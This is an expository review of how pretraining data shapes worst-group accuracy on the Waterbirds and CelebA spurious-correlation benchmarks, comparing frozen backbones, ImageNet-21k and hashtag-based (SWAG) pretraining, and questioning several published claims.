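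On CelebA, every network improved with training. The best frozen backbone scored 88.3% and the best trained one 92.2%, but these are different networks, so the 3.9-point gap doesn't measure the effect of training. The gap is also only seven of the 180 test photographs of blond men, if that is the worst group in both cases. The two frozen backbones differ by more, with 73.1% for the ResNet-50 and 88.3% for the ConvNeXt XLarge. They differ in architecture, size and pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters. On CelebA too, a frozen network can match a fully fine-tuned ResNet-50.

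Izmailov and colleagues also measured how well a new head could predict the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, training did not make the background consistently easier or harder to predict. On CelebA, gender became less predictable in many of the networks, which is surprising because gender helps to predict hair color in the training data. Training on two labels may compress the features toward the distinction between those labels and weaken other information. The classifiers were still not fair, and the best CelebA network had a WGA of only 51% with its original head.

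### Why birds transfer better than hair color

The team attributes the strong Waterbirds score to ImageNet-22k having many of the dataset's bird types as classes. *Birds look like cars* (2025), a study of interpretable image classifiers, notes that some classes in the smaller ImageNet-1k also overlap with those of Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), the collection of 200 species from which Waterbirds takes its birds.

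A network that has learned to separate species needs very little more to separate waterbirds from landbirds. Suppose the images of species i form a tight cluster in feature space around a mean μᵢ, and the means of the different species are linearly independent. Then for any choice of labels yᵢ = ±1 there is a weight vector w with

w·μᵢ = yᵢ for every species i.

A linear head can sort the species into any two classes, including the two Waterbirds classes. Linear independence requires at least as many features as species, and a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features for CUB's 200 species.

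The readout can learn little about species because each balanced set has 532 images, fewer than three per species on average. It has to rely on features that already group similar birds together.

ImageNet-21k has enough suitable pictures to teach a network most of the distinctions between CUB's 200 bird species, based on a result in *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026). The paper proposes a way to send a dataset without sending its images. The receiver already has ImageNet-21k, and the sender transmits only new labels for some of its pictures. For CUB, a network trained on 1% of the ImageNet-21k pictures, relabeled as CUB species, reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

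Hair color is different because it varies within object categories. When a photograph of a blond person and one of a dark-haired person have the same object label, giving them different features does not in itself lower the training loss. Any hair color information in a frozen network therefore has to come from features learned for other purposes, such as color and texture detectors. The frozen ResNet-50's mean accuracy was only 80.9% on CelebA, compared with 89.7% on Waterbirds, so the weakness extends beyond one small group. Still, the ConvNeXt XLarge result shows that features learned for other purposes can capture hair color quite well.

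This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not isolate it. A direct test would remove all bird classes from ImageNet, pretrain the same architecture on the remaining classes, and repeat the frozen readout on both datasets. If the labels are responsible, accuracy should fall sharply on Waterbirds and hardly change on CelebA.

### Copies of test images in the pretraining data

ImageNet and CUB may also share some photographs, because the images in both come from the internet. Published estimates of this overlap range from almost none to about 5%.

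*Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues, 2018) gives the high estimate, that about 5% of CUB's validation images also appear in the ImageNet-1k training set. It mentions this in passing and doesn't explain how the images were counted. The validation set is CUB's official test split of 5,794 images, the same number as in the Waterbirds test set, so the estimate probably applies directly to Waterbirds, where it would amount to about 290 images.

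*A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* gives the low estimate. It reports that only 2 of CUB's 11,788 images are in ImageNet-21k, neither in the paper's test subset. The method looked for nearly identical pixel values, so it could miss cropped, resized or recompressed copies.

The 2 CUB images are best treated as a minimum, because the pixel method appears to miss many near-duplicates. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) used a neural network to detect them, with a threshold that allowed some false alarms in order to miss very few copies. It found 840 CIFAR-10 images in the ImageNet training set, while the pixel method found none in the larger ImageNet-21k. The counts were 49 and 4 for Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, and closer, at 285 and 244, for a set of cat and dog photographs.

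The 2018 paper didn't check CUB, but it flagged 0.94% of the test images in Birdsnap, another collection of bird photographs. Other web collections contain some CUB pictures too. Mahajan's team found copies of 10 of CUB's 5,794 test images among the Instagram pictures they used for pretraining. *Billion-scale semi-supervised learning for image classification* (2019) removed 218 images from a collection of 100 million Flickr photographs to avoid overlap with CUB.

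Even the highest estimate would change the Waterbirds results very little. If 5% of the images in every group are copies and the network classifies all of them correctly, a measured accuracy of 94.0% corresponds to (94.0 − 5)/95 = 93.7% on the other images, a difference of 0.3 points. For the ResNet-50's 88.2%, the difference is 0.6 points. The effect was also small on CIFAR-10, where the best fine-tuned network in the 2018 paper scored 98.04% on the full test set and 98.02% without the duplicates. Each Waterbirds image also shows the bird pasted onto a new background, so the network has never seen the exact test image.

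Duplicate photographs therefore explain very little of the frozen networks' success. Category overlap is a more likely cause, and removing duplicates does not eliminate it.

### Four frozen backbones on Waterbirds and Spawrious

If prior knowledge of birds determines the score, then networks that are better at recognizing bird species should also do better on Waterbirds. Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, published numbers that allow a rough check. Their aim was to compress a training set into one synthetic image per class. As a reference they also trained linear heads on the full, real datasets, using four frozen vision transformers of the same size:

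- CLIP, which learned from captions.
- DINOv2, which learned from images alone.
- EVA-02, which combines filling in hidden patches with features from a CLIP-type network.
- MoCo-v3, which learned to give two crops of one photograph similar features.

One of their datasets, Spawrious, has four dog breeds and four environments. The team describes training images with bulldogs in forests, corgis in deserts, dachshunds on mountains and labradors in snow. In the test images, each breed appears in an environment that was paired with another breed in training. A head that used only the environment would get every test image wrong, while random guessing would get 25% right.

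The team also trained heads to recognize the 200 species of CUB and the 120 breeds of Stanford Dogs, two datasets without a deliberate spurious correlation.

| Frozen backbone | Waterbirds | CUB species | Spawrious | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 95.5% | 90.2% | 78.1% | 88.6% |
| EVA-02 | 90.4% | 84.0% | 50.1% | 82.6% |
| CLIP | 86.0% | 77.5% | 50.4% | 76.9% |
| MoCo-v3 | 74.3% | 43.7% | 35.8% | 72.3% |

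These numbers are all plain test accuracy, so the Waterbirds column isn't comparable with the WGA results above. The heads are linear probes trained on biased data. Every backbone used the same training settings, which may have suited some better than others. As described, the procedure also stopped training when *test* accuracy had not improved for 50 epochs, so the scores may be slightly too high.

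Plain accuracy is hard to interpret on Waterbirds because 77.8% of the test images show landbirds. A head that labelled every bird a landbird would score 77.8%, more than MoCo-v3's 74.3%. The paper's heads trained only on the synthetic images seem to do this, scoring 77.9% with CLIP, 78.0% with EVA-02 and 77.8% with MoCo-v3.

Even with 95.5% overall accuracy, DINOv2 could do much worse on one group. It misclassifies about 260 images, so its worst-group accuracy could be anywhere from 59%, if all the errors were in one waterbird group, to 95.5%, if every group had the same error rate. CLIP misclassifies about 810 images, enough to get an entire waterbird group wrong.

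The four backbones rank in the same order on Waterbirds as on CUB species, as we would expect if the Waterbirds score depended largely on how well a network could already recognize birds. This evidence is weak, because there are only four networks and a better network may do better on everything. The clearest case is MoCo-v3, which recognized fewer than half of the CUB birds correctly even without a misleading background, so its low Waterbirds score may not reflect unusual reliance on backgrounds.

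Spawrious gives a different result. MoCo-v3 scored 72.3% on the 120 breeds of Stanford Dogs, close to CLIP's 76.9%, but only 35.8% on the four breeds of Spawrious. Stanford Dogs takes its photographs from ImageNet, on which MoCo-v3 trained without labels, so the 72.3% may be somewhat inflated. It still indicates that MoCo-v3's features contain a lot of information about breeds. The head probably causes the low score on Spawrious. If every training image of a breed has the same environment, breed and environment predict the labels equally well, and the head will favor whichever is more prominent in the features.

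Cazenavette and colleagues attribute MoCo-v3's failure to its focus on backgrounds. Their evidence is that the synthetic images show recognizable dogs when they come from DINOv2 but almost only scenery when they come from MoCo-v3. The method adjusts these images until they change a linear head in the same direction as the biased training set would, so the images show what a head would learn from the biased data. They can't show whether the features also contain usable information about the dogs. A balanced readout on the four backbones would show whether they do.

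### What a high Waterbirds score can show

A readout score after fine-tuning reflects both what pretraining put into the features and what the biased training data did to them. The ConvNeXt scored 94.0% before fine-tuning on Waterbirds and 94.3% after, so the training left its bird features usable. Because it already had those features, its scores don't show that a network would learn them from data in which the background predicts 95% of the labels. The ResNet-50, trained on the same data from random weights, scored 53.9%.

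Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary metric for feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining. Their argument also applies to comparisons between pretrained networks, since one may score higher than another just because it has seen more labeled birds.

Waterbirds is still a reasonable test of how a head weights features, since a balanced head alone raises the WGA of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 by 18 points. It leaves much less room for improving the features themselves. Papers that claim such an improvement should at least report the readout on the pretrained weights before any fine-tuning, so that readers can see how much of the core feature was already there.

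Recent papers on new training methods, such as *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, still use the same combination of network and data. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) train a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and justify the choice by citing earlier work.

Park's method shows why the starting weights matter for such claims. It computes the average features of each group, then takes two differences: between backgrounds within a class, and between classes within a background. An extra loss term discourages the head from aligning with the first difference and encourages it to align with the second. In the paper's analysis, the worst-group error in the usual case is

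Φ(½S − ½C),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. S is the head's alignment with the background difference multiplied by the size of that difference, and C is the same product for the class difference. A backbone that already separates bird species is likely to have a large class difference, and so a large C, before the method changes anything.

The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds, 0.9 points above the best competing method in the paper, but a frozen ResNet-50 with a balanced readout already reaches 88.2%. The method's 91.4% on CelebA is better evidence of learning on the task, because a frozen ResNet-50 reaches only 73.1% there.

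A replacement for Waterbirds would need a core feature that pretraining doesn't already cover. Spawrious doesn't meet this condition, since ImageNet's classes include many dog breeds. Izmailov and colleagues point to satellite photographs and chest X-rays, which look so unlike ImageNet pictures that a network has to learn the relevant features from the task's data. On both, every network they tested scored higher with a newly fitted head after training on the task than before, although for the X-rays they fitted the head to all the validation images without balancing the groups.

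## Supervised pretraining on ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k

The frozen ConvNeXt that scored 94.0% on Waterbirds was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, while the frozen ResNet-50 that scored 88.2% was pretrained only on ImageNet-1k. The two networks also differ in architecture and size, so the larger dataset's contribution can't be determined from these scores. Measuring it requires comparing networks that differ only in their pretraining data, and few published comparisons come close to this.

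### What finer labels could add

ImageNet-1k has about 1,300 training images per class. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of ImageNet-21k with 12.7 million training images and 21,843 labels. That is ten times as many images as ImageNet-1k, but only about 580 per label. The labels come from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree from general to specific. A network trained on the larger dataset therefore gets more images, more kinds of object and finer distinctions between them, and any of these could improve its features.

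Hong and colleagues explain why the finer distinctions might matter. A network trained to separate cats from dogs can classify most pictures by ear shape. Once it detects ears, its training loss is already low, so further training teaches it little about fur, and it will fail on a close-up of fur. If the labels are breeds instead, ear shape is no longer enough, and the network has to learn the details that distinguish one breed from another.

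They prove a version of this for a two-layer convolutional network. Each class has one common feature, present in all its training images, and k subclasses, each with its own feature. Under coarse labels, a subclass feature appears in only 1/k of the class's images, so the network's response to it grows about k times more slowly than its response to the common feature. Growth nearly stops once the loss is small, when the response to the common feature is of order log d, where d is the dimension of an image patch, and the response to a subclass feature is of order (log d)/k. Under subclass labels, both features appear equally often within each subclass and grow at similar speeds. The resulting network can classify images that lack the common feature, while the coarsely trained one misclassifies a constant fraction of them.

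The proof involves no spurious feature, so applying it to Waterbirds requires a further argument. Water in the background helps separate waterbirds from landbirds, but it can't separate a gull from a tern, so training on species labels encourages a model to learn features of the bird. It also encourages the model to learn background features when two species live in different habitats. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

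### Original-head accuracy on Waterbirds

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned pretrained networks on Waterbirds with standard training and reported worst-group accuracy (WGA) with the original head. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that processes an image as patches of 16 by 16 pixels, reached 89.3% after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. DeiT-B/16, which has the same architecture but was pretrained only on ImageNet-1k, reached 44.6%. The 50-layer BiT R50x1, from the ResNet-based "Big Transfer" family of convolutional networks, reached 75.1% with ImageNet-21k pretraining and 63.5% with ImageNet-1k.

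The gap is almost 45 points for the transformers and less than 12 for BiT. The transformer comparison is less reliable because DeiT also uses a different training recipe, including different data augmentation (random changes to the training images). The BiT networks share an architecture and come from the same family of releases, but the ImageNet-21k network may have trained for longer, since the same number of passes over ten times as many images means ten times as many updates.

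The published version of the study, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal and Li, 2023), replaced DeiT with the later DeiT-III and added ConvNeXt and Swin, another type of transformer. It includes twelve pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair have the same architecture, but one was pretrained on ImageNet-1k and the other on ImageNet-21k. The table shows their original-head WGA on Waterbirds, in that order.

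| Family | Smallest network | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 63.5% → 75.1% | 64.9% → 77.5% | 60.3% → 80.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 63.2% → 69.6% | 67.6% → 74.2% | 66.1% → 76.7% |
| DeiT-III | 65.1% → 76.2% | 69.8% → 80.8% | 69.6% → 82.5% |
| Swin | 50.7% → 78.5% | 62.5% → 83.2% | 61.7% → 87.5% |

In all twelve pairs, the network pretrained on ImageNet-21k scores higher, by 6 to 28 points (median 12). The largest DeiT-III gains 13 points from ImageNet-21k, less than a third of the 45-point gap between ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B/16, although all three networks have about 86 million weights. With ImageNet-1k alone, this DeiT-III scores 69.6%, 25 points more than DeiT-B/16. The dataset can't explain that difference, so most of the 45-point gap probably comes from the training recipe.

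Changing the recipe also reversed a conclusion about architecture. The 2022 version concluded that transformers pretrained on ImageNet-1k are less robust than convolutional networks of similar size. In the newer results, DeiT-III pretrained on ImageNet-1k beats BiT and ConvNeXt in every column of the table.

The effect of network size depends on the pretraining data. Larger networks score higher in every family when pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but there is no steady pattern with ImageNet-1k, where the largest of the three BiT networks scores lowest. Ghosal and Li connect this to earlier theoretical work by Sagawa and colleagues, which showed that enlarging a network beyond the point where it fits all its training data can hurt performance on minority groups. Every network in the table classified all its training images correctly, including those in the minority groups, so the networks differ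 only on new images.

On CelebA, the same comparison gave smaller gains, between 1.5 and 6.5 points for DeiT-III and BiT. These scores are not comparable with the CelebA results above because Ghosal and Li used gray hair as the label instead of blond hair. Men make up 80% of the 4,010 gray-haired people in their training data, a weaker correlation than the one between blond hair and women. Original-head WGA was between 83% and 94%.

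### Augmentation and the number of counterexamples

The size of the ImageNet-21k advantage also depends on the augmentation used in fine-tuning. Ghosal and Li fine-tuned the two versions of BiT R50x1 under seven augmentation settings, and the ImageNet-21k version had the higher WGA in all seven, by 12 to 21 points. However, a single augmentation can lower WGA by more than the larger dataset raises it. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels accordingly, lowered the ImageNet-21k network's WGA from 75.1% to 40.8%, possibly because the pasted rectangle often contains background but no bird. RandAugment, which applies random distortions and color changes, raised it from 75.1% to 78.7%.

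Ghosal and Li attribute the advantage to better generalization from the few training images that break the correlation. They tested this by shrinking Waterbirds while keeping the group proportions. A quarter of the dataset has 1,199 images, only 13 of which show waterbirds on land. The largest DeiT-III pretrained on ImageNet-21k scored 71.7% with this quarter, while the same model pretrained on ImageNet-1k scored 69.6% with the full dataset. The larger pretraining set roughly made up for the missing task data in all three DeiT-III and all three BiT networks. Each network's score with ImageNet-21k and a quarter of the data was within three points of its score with ImageNet-1k and all the data.

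However, when the dataset was cut to a tenth of its size, leaving five waterbirds on land, the largest DeiT-III fell to 60.6% and BiT R50x1 to 49.3%. The experiment also reduced the number of ordinary images, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from having fewer counterexamples. A separate test removed only waterbirds on land. With 90% of them gone, BiT R50x1 fell to nearly random performance, while a small vision transformer declined less.

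### Swapping the background

A low WGA shows that a network fails on some group but not that the background caused the failure. Ghosal and colleagues therefore pasted each bird onto both a water and a land background and checked whether the prediction changed. For N pairs of images xᵢ and x̄ᵢ showing the same bird, their *consistency measure* is

(number of pairs with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(x̄ᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / (number of pairs with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ),

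where f is the network's prediction and yᵢ is the correct label. It is the share of correct predictions that survive a change of background.

| Network | Pretraining | WGA | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 89.3% | 93.9% |
| DeiT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | 44.6% | 71.9% |
| BiT R50x3 | ImageNet-21k | 80.5% | 92.9% |
| BiT R50x3 | ImageNet-1k | 60.3% | 77.8% |
| BiT R50x1 | ImageNet-21k | 75.1% | 88.9% |
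| BiT R50x1 | ImageNet-1k | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k change their predictions much less often, which supports the view that they rely less on the background. However, consistency is a lenient measure. A network that classified every bird as a landbird would have a consistency of 100%, because its correct predictions would never change. Consistency is also averaged over all birds, most of which are landbirds, so it can be high even when a network does poorly on waterbirds. This may be why ViT-B/16 and BiT R50x3 differ by 9 points in WGA but only 1 point in consistency.

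Some of the test birds may also have appeared in the fine-tuning data. The team used 11,788 pairs, exactly the number of images in CUB. If each image supplied one pair, 4,795 of the birds were also used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuned networks classify those birds almost perfectly, which would raise all the scores and probably narrow the differences between them.

### What the linear probe tested

To test whether better pretrained features explain the robustness, Ghosal and Li froze six ImageNet-21k networks and trained only a new head on Waterbirds. WGA was low, falling from 89.3% with full fine-tuning to 68.3% for ViT-B/16 and from 75.1% to 62.1% for BiT R50x1. They concluded that strong pretrained features alone do not explain the improvement in robustness.

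The experiment doesn't support that conclusion because all six networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which leaves no comparison with a smaller dataset. Its linear heads were also trained on biased data, so the low scores may come from the heads rather than the features. The frozen ConvNeXt reached 94.0% with a head trained on balanced data, which shows that ImageNet-21k features can separate the birds very well, at least in that architecture.

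Accuracy on the training images suggests two different failures.

| Frozen network | WGA on training images | WGA on test images |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti/16 | 13.2% | 0.1% |
| ViT-S/16 | 39.3% | 35.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.3% | 68.3% |
| BiT R50x1 | 98.0% | 62.1% |
| BiT R50x3 | 100% | 68.3% |

The head of ViT-Ti/16, the smallest transformer, has only 192 features and didn't fit even the minority images it trained on. The BiT heads fitted nearly all of theirs but failed on many new ones. An analysis by Holstege and colleagues suggests how the BiT heads' failure can arise. When a linear head can fit every training example, gradient descent on the logistic loss moves toward the max-margin classifier, which separates the classes with the smallest weights. In their synthetic data, this classifier used the large spurious feature for most examples and noise to fit the exceptions. Fitting noise gives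 perfect training accuracy but doesn't help with new examples that break the correlation.

### In-distribution accuracy and the balanced readout

A balanced readout avoids this problem, and Izmailov and colleagues applied it to the 78 networks they had fine-tuned on each dataset. A ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then ImageNet-1k had the top readout scores, 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. With its original head, it scored 88.9% on Waterbirds, almost the same as ViT-B/16. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, so ViT-B/16's high score doesn't show that transformers have a special advantage.

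Across the 78 networks, WGA after a balanced readout rose roughly linearly with mean accuracy, weighted by the group proportions in the training data, on both Waterbirds and CelebA. The networks with the highest mean accuracy also had the highest readout WGA. Original-head WGA followed mean accuracy less closely. On Waterbirds, many networks had an original-head WGA near 20% regardless of their mean accuracy. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 with a mean accuracy of 95.45% had the highest original-head WGA, at 51%. A ConvNeXt XLarge had a higher mean accuracy, 96.2%, but a lower original-head WGA.

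The group proportions help explain this pattern. A rule that uses only the background is right on 95% of the Waterbirds training distribution, so a network needs to recognize birds to do much better than that. High mean accuracy is therefore evidence of good core features, which the readout measures, but much weaker evidence of how the head weights them. Waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the training distribution, so if accuracy on that group fell from 90% to 20%, mean accuracy would drop by only 0.8 points.

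If the straight line fully described the networks, anyone choosing between two of them could compare their mean accuracy after fine-tuning and ignore the pretraining data. The data could still explain why one network is more accurate, since pretraining on ImageNet-21k may raise mean accuracy and readout WGA together and so move the network up the line. A separate effect of the data would put ImageNet-21k networks above the line, with better core features than their mean accuracy predicts. Izmailov and colleagues fitted one line per dataset to all the networks and didn't report whether those with larger-scale pretraining lie above it.

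Their collection would make such an effect hard to isolate. The older networks, such as AlexNet, VGG and the ResNets, were all trained on ImageNet-1k, while those pretrained on ImageNet-22k are recent transformers and ConvNeXts, many of them very large. The team also used the same fine-tuning settings for every network and acknowledges that these were poor for some of the vision transformers. They expect more tuning to improve results for all the networks, especially transformers. A low score may therefore reflect a bad learning rate instead of bad pretraining, and the finding that transformers and convolutional networks behave alike is also provisional.

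The fine-tuned ConvNeXt Large scores 97.2% on Waterbirds with the extra ImageNet-1k stage and 94.3% without it, which is the closest the results come to a matched comparison. If the two models differ only in that stage, returning to a smaller dataset with coarser labels improved the features. It is also unclear whether such a stage improves the features of networks that first train on hashtags. The 2.9-point difference is about 19 images in a waterbird group, so confirming it would take repeated runs.

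### Changing one property of the data at a time

ImageNet-21k differs from ImageNet-1k in its number of images and classes, how fine its labels are, and its subjects, which include many more bird species. Two studies varied some of these properties separately, but neither measured worst-group accuracy (WGA).

Hong and colleagues pretrained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21k six times, changing only the labels, which they replaced each time with more general ones from higher in the WordNet tree. They then tested the networks on ImageNet-1k, either with a new head on frozen features or with full fine-tuning.

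| Number of pretraining labels | Accuracy, frozen | Accuracy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 21,843 | 81.5% | 82.5% |
| 5,995 | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| 2,281 | 75.7% | 80.3% |
| 519 | 69.0% | 77.5% |
| 160 | 63.7% | 75.5% |
| 38 | 57.4% | 72.8% |

Label fineness clearly affects the features here. The gap between the finest and coarsest labels is 24 points with a frozen backbone and 10 after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning closes more than half of it. But the task, ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 narrow classes, which favors networks that learned narrow distinctions. The gap may not carry over to Waterbirds and CelebA, which have two broad classes each.

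In a second test, closer to that situation, networks had to decide whether an ImageNet-21k picture shows a living thing. After fine-tuning, the network pretrained on all 21,843 labels had an error of 6.6%, compared with 7.9% for one trained only on the two-way task. With frozen features, the network pretrained on all the labels did worse, with an error of 12.5% compared with 8.3%, probably because the other network had learned its features for exactly this task. The team ran each pretraining only once, so small differences are uncertain.

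Finer labels also help only if they match visible differences. A ResNet-34 was pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, using labels from different levels of the biological classification, then fine-tuned to recognize 11 broad groups. Error fell from 5.25% with 11 pretraining classes to 4.79% with 1,103, then stayed about the same up to 6,485. Pretraining with random class labels raised the error above 6%. Splitting the ImageNet-1k classes into automatically generated clusters did not help either, perhaps because each cluster had too few images.

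In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) also varied the number of images. They fine-tuned networks to identify 182 animal species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, then measured effective robustness on photographs from cameras in new places.

- *Number of images.* Fewer ImageNet images meant less robustness. Still, 25,000 images were enough for a clear gain over random weights, while 5,000 gave almost none.
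- *Label fineness.* Merging the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 232 broader ones reduced robustness slightly. Even five broad classes left the networks well ahead of those trained from scratch.
- *Classes or images per class.* With the total fixed at 60,000 images, using four times as many classes made no difference compared with using four times as many images per class. The same was true at 300,000.
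- *Subject.* Networks pretrained only on ImageNet's objects were as robust as those pretrained only on its animals, although the task was to identify animals.

Bird classes could still explain the high scores on Waterbirds despite the last result, because effective robustness and WGA measure different things. The networks pretrained on animals had slightly higher scores overall. WGA would count that improvement, whereas effective robustness subtracts any improvement that ordinary performance predicts. New cameras are also a different kind of shift from Waterbirds, where the test images come from the same four groups as the training images. These findings therefore don't establish which property of ImageNet-21k raises WGA, though they make the number of images a strong candidate.

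Recent work on spurious correlations rarely varies the pretrained network. *Let Samples Speak* (2025), for example, uses a ResNet-50 because most earlier papers did. Hong's six networks would be a better place to start, since they share an architecture, a training recipe and every pretraining image. Applying a balanced readout to each of them on Waterbirds and CelebA would directly measure how label fineness affects core features. If species labels are the important factor, readout WGA on Waterbirds should fall sharply at the level where the labels stop distinguishing kinds of bird, while WGA on CelebA should change much less.

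## Pretraining on hashtagged web images

ImageNet-21k has only about 14 million images, partly because labeling by hand is slow. Hashtags are noisier than hand-made labels, but there are billions of tagged images. Using hashtags as training labels is a form of *weak supervision*. Mahajan and colleagues trained networks this way on up to 3.5 billion Instagram photographs. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (Singh, Gustafson and colleagues, 2022) updated the method with newer architectures and released the resulting weights as SWAG.

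### How a hashtag becomes a training target

Singh and colleagues started with the hashtags that US users had put on public Instagram posts more than once. They kept only those with a WordNet meaning in one of six categories: animals, artifacts, food, natural objects, plants and events. This excluded tags such as #newyork. They then merged tags with the same meanings, such as #eggplant and #aubergine. These two steps reduced about 75,000 hashtags to 27,000 labels. Finally, they collected 3.6 billion public photographs from many countries, each with at least one of these tags.

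If a photograph has K tags, the target probability is 1/K for each of them and zero for every other label. Training minimizes

−(1/K) · Σₕ log pₕ,

where the sum runs over the photograph's tags and pₕ is the probability the network gives to tag h. Suppose someone tags a picture #gull and #beach. The best prediction gives each label a probability of one half, so the network has to recognize both the bird and its background. If the owner wrote only #beach, any probability the network gives to "gull" raises the loss, even though there is a gull in the picture.

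People choose hashtags so that others can find their pictures, often by the setting. Beaches, lakes and mountains count as natural objects in WordNet, so these tags pass the filter. In ImageNet, the label usually names an object, and the background is useful only for predicting that object.

The sampling gives less weight to common scene tags. A tag that appears on f photographs has weight f^(−1/2), and each photograph gets the weight of its rarest tag. A picture tagged with both #beach and the name of an unusual bird is therefore sampled at the bird tag's higher rate. Photographs with a tag that appears on fewer than 5,000 images make up 30% of the training examples.

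SWAG may be less useful for CelebA because the six categories leave out people, body parts and attributes. The filter probably dropped #blonde, for example, although it kept #redhead, probably because the redhead is also a species of duck.

Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on CUB and Places, the sources of the Waterbirds images. With ViT-B/16 and images of the same size, SWAG scored 59.1% on Places and ImageNet-21k scored 58.2%. On CUB, SWAG scored 89.8% and ImageNet-21k scored 90.8%, though ImageNet-21k's overlap with the test images may have raised its score. Pretraining on hashtags thus seems to prepare a network about as well as ImageNet-21k does for recognizing birds, and slightly better for recognizing backgrounds.

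### Frozen SWAG features on Waterbirds

Mehta and colleagues tested 18 architectures on Waterbirds: five ResNets, eight RegNetYs (another family of convolutional networks) and five vision transformers. They used public weights pretrained on ImageNet-1k, on SWAG, or on SWAG followed by full fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. They froze each backbone and trained a linear probe on the biased data without using group labels. For each network, they tried three learning rates and three weight decays, used group labels to choose the combination with the best validation WGA, and averaged three runs.

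The table shows WGA for the six architectures with SWAG weights. The last column gives the image width, in pixels, that Singh and colleagues used in the added ImageNet stage. SWAG pretraining used images 224 pixels wide.

| Network | ImageNet-1k | SWAG | SWAG, then ImageNet-1k | Image width in added stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 65.3% | 74.9% | 77.8% | 384 |
| ViT-L/16 | 66.7% | 78.9% | 87.1% | 512 |
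| ViT-H/14 | – | 82.1% | 90.1% | 518 |
| RegNetY 16GF | 64.6% | 80.8% | 83.1% | 384 |
| RegNetY 32GF | 67.2% | 83.0% | 85.7% | 384 |
| RegNetY 128GF | – | 84.4% | 87.4% | 384 |

SWAG pretraining beat ImageNet-1k pretraining by 10 to 16 points in all four architectures available with both, far more than the variation between runs. With SWAG, larger networks did better than smaller ones in both families. With ImageNet-1k alone, size made little difference, and the best of the 16 networks was an ordinary ResNet-50 at 69.7%. Ghosal and Li found the same pattern with ImageNet-21k.

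The paper's comparisons with other methods are less convincing. Its abstract compares ViT-H/14's 90% with 72% for "standard training from scratch", but that baseline is a ResNet-50 that started with ImageNet weights and was fully fine-tuned on Waterbirds. Kirichenko's ResNet-50, which did start from random weights, scored 6.9%. The abstract also compares ViT-H/14 with group DRO, which reached 89.2% using a ResNet-50, a network with about 1/25 as many weights. The difference of 0.9 points is no larger than the standard deviation of the ViT-H/14 runs.

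Mehta and colleagues conclude that large transformers do better than large convolutional networks. But with SWAG pretraining alone, the convolutional RegNetY 128GF scores 84.4%, while the transformer ViT-H/14, which has about as many weights, scores 82.1%. The transformer leads only after the ImageNet stage, which used larger images for ViT-H/14 than for the RegNetY.

### What the added ImageNet stage contributes

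Fine-tuning on ImageNet after SWAG raised WGA in all six networks. This may be because ImageNet's labels name objects, so the extra stage makes objects more prominent in the features and scenes less so. The networks may also learn more about birds, since ImageNet has many bird classes and its labels are cleaner than hashtags.

Judging by the table, image size may be a third reason. The four networks fine-tuned at 384 pixels gained between 2.3 and 3.0 points, while the two fine-tuned at 512 and 518 pixels gained about 8. Network size probably doesn't explain the difference, because RegNetY 128GF is as large as ViT-H/14 and gained only 3.0. A vision transformer normally runs at the image size of its last training stage, so the head probably also received features from larger images, where small details such as the shape of a bill are easier to see.

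Some evidence for the first explanation comes from outside Waterbirds. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, measured reliance on backgrounds with composite pictures from ImageNet-9, a set of nine broad object classes. They compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class and onto backgrounds from random classes. A larger drop from the first to the second means the network relies more on the background.

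| Network | ImageNet-1k only | SWAG, new head on frozen features | SWAG, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 5.4 points | 10.4 points | 4.4 points |
| ViT-L/16 | 6.5 points | 7.3 points | 2.9 points |

Both SWAG versions have heads trained on ImageNet-1k. The version with frozen hashtag features relied on backgrounds more than a network trained only on ImageNet, as we would expect if networks learn about scenes as well as objects from hashtags. The fully fine-tuned version relied on them less than the ImageNet-only network. This result concerns objects in general, so bird labels are unlikely to fully explain the Waterbirds results. Image size could still be a cause, because fine-tuning used larger images here too.

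The ImageNet stage can also teach a new shortcut. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to test images, accuracy on the carton class rose by 6 points for the frozen ViT-L/16 and by 20 points for the fine-tuned one. The class has only 50 test pictures, so the gap between the two gains is seven images, but ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14 changed in the same direction.

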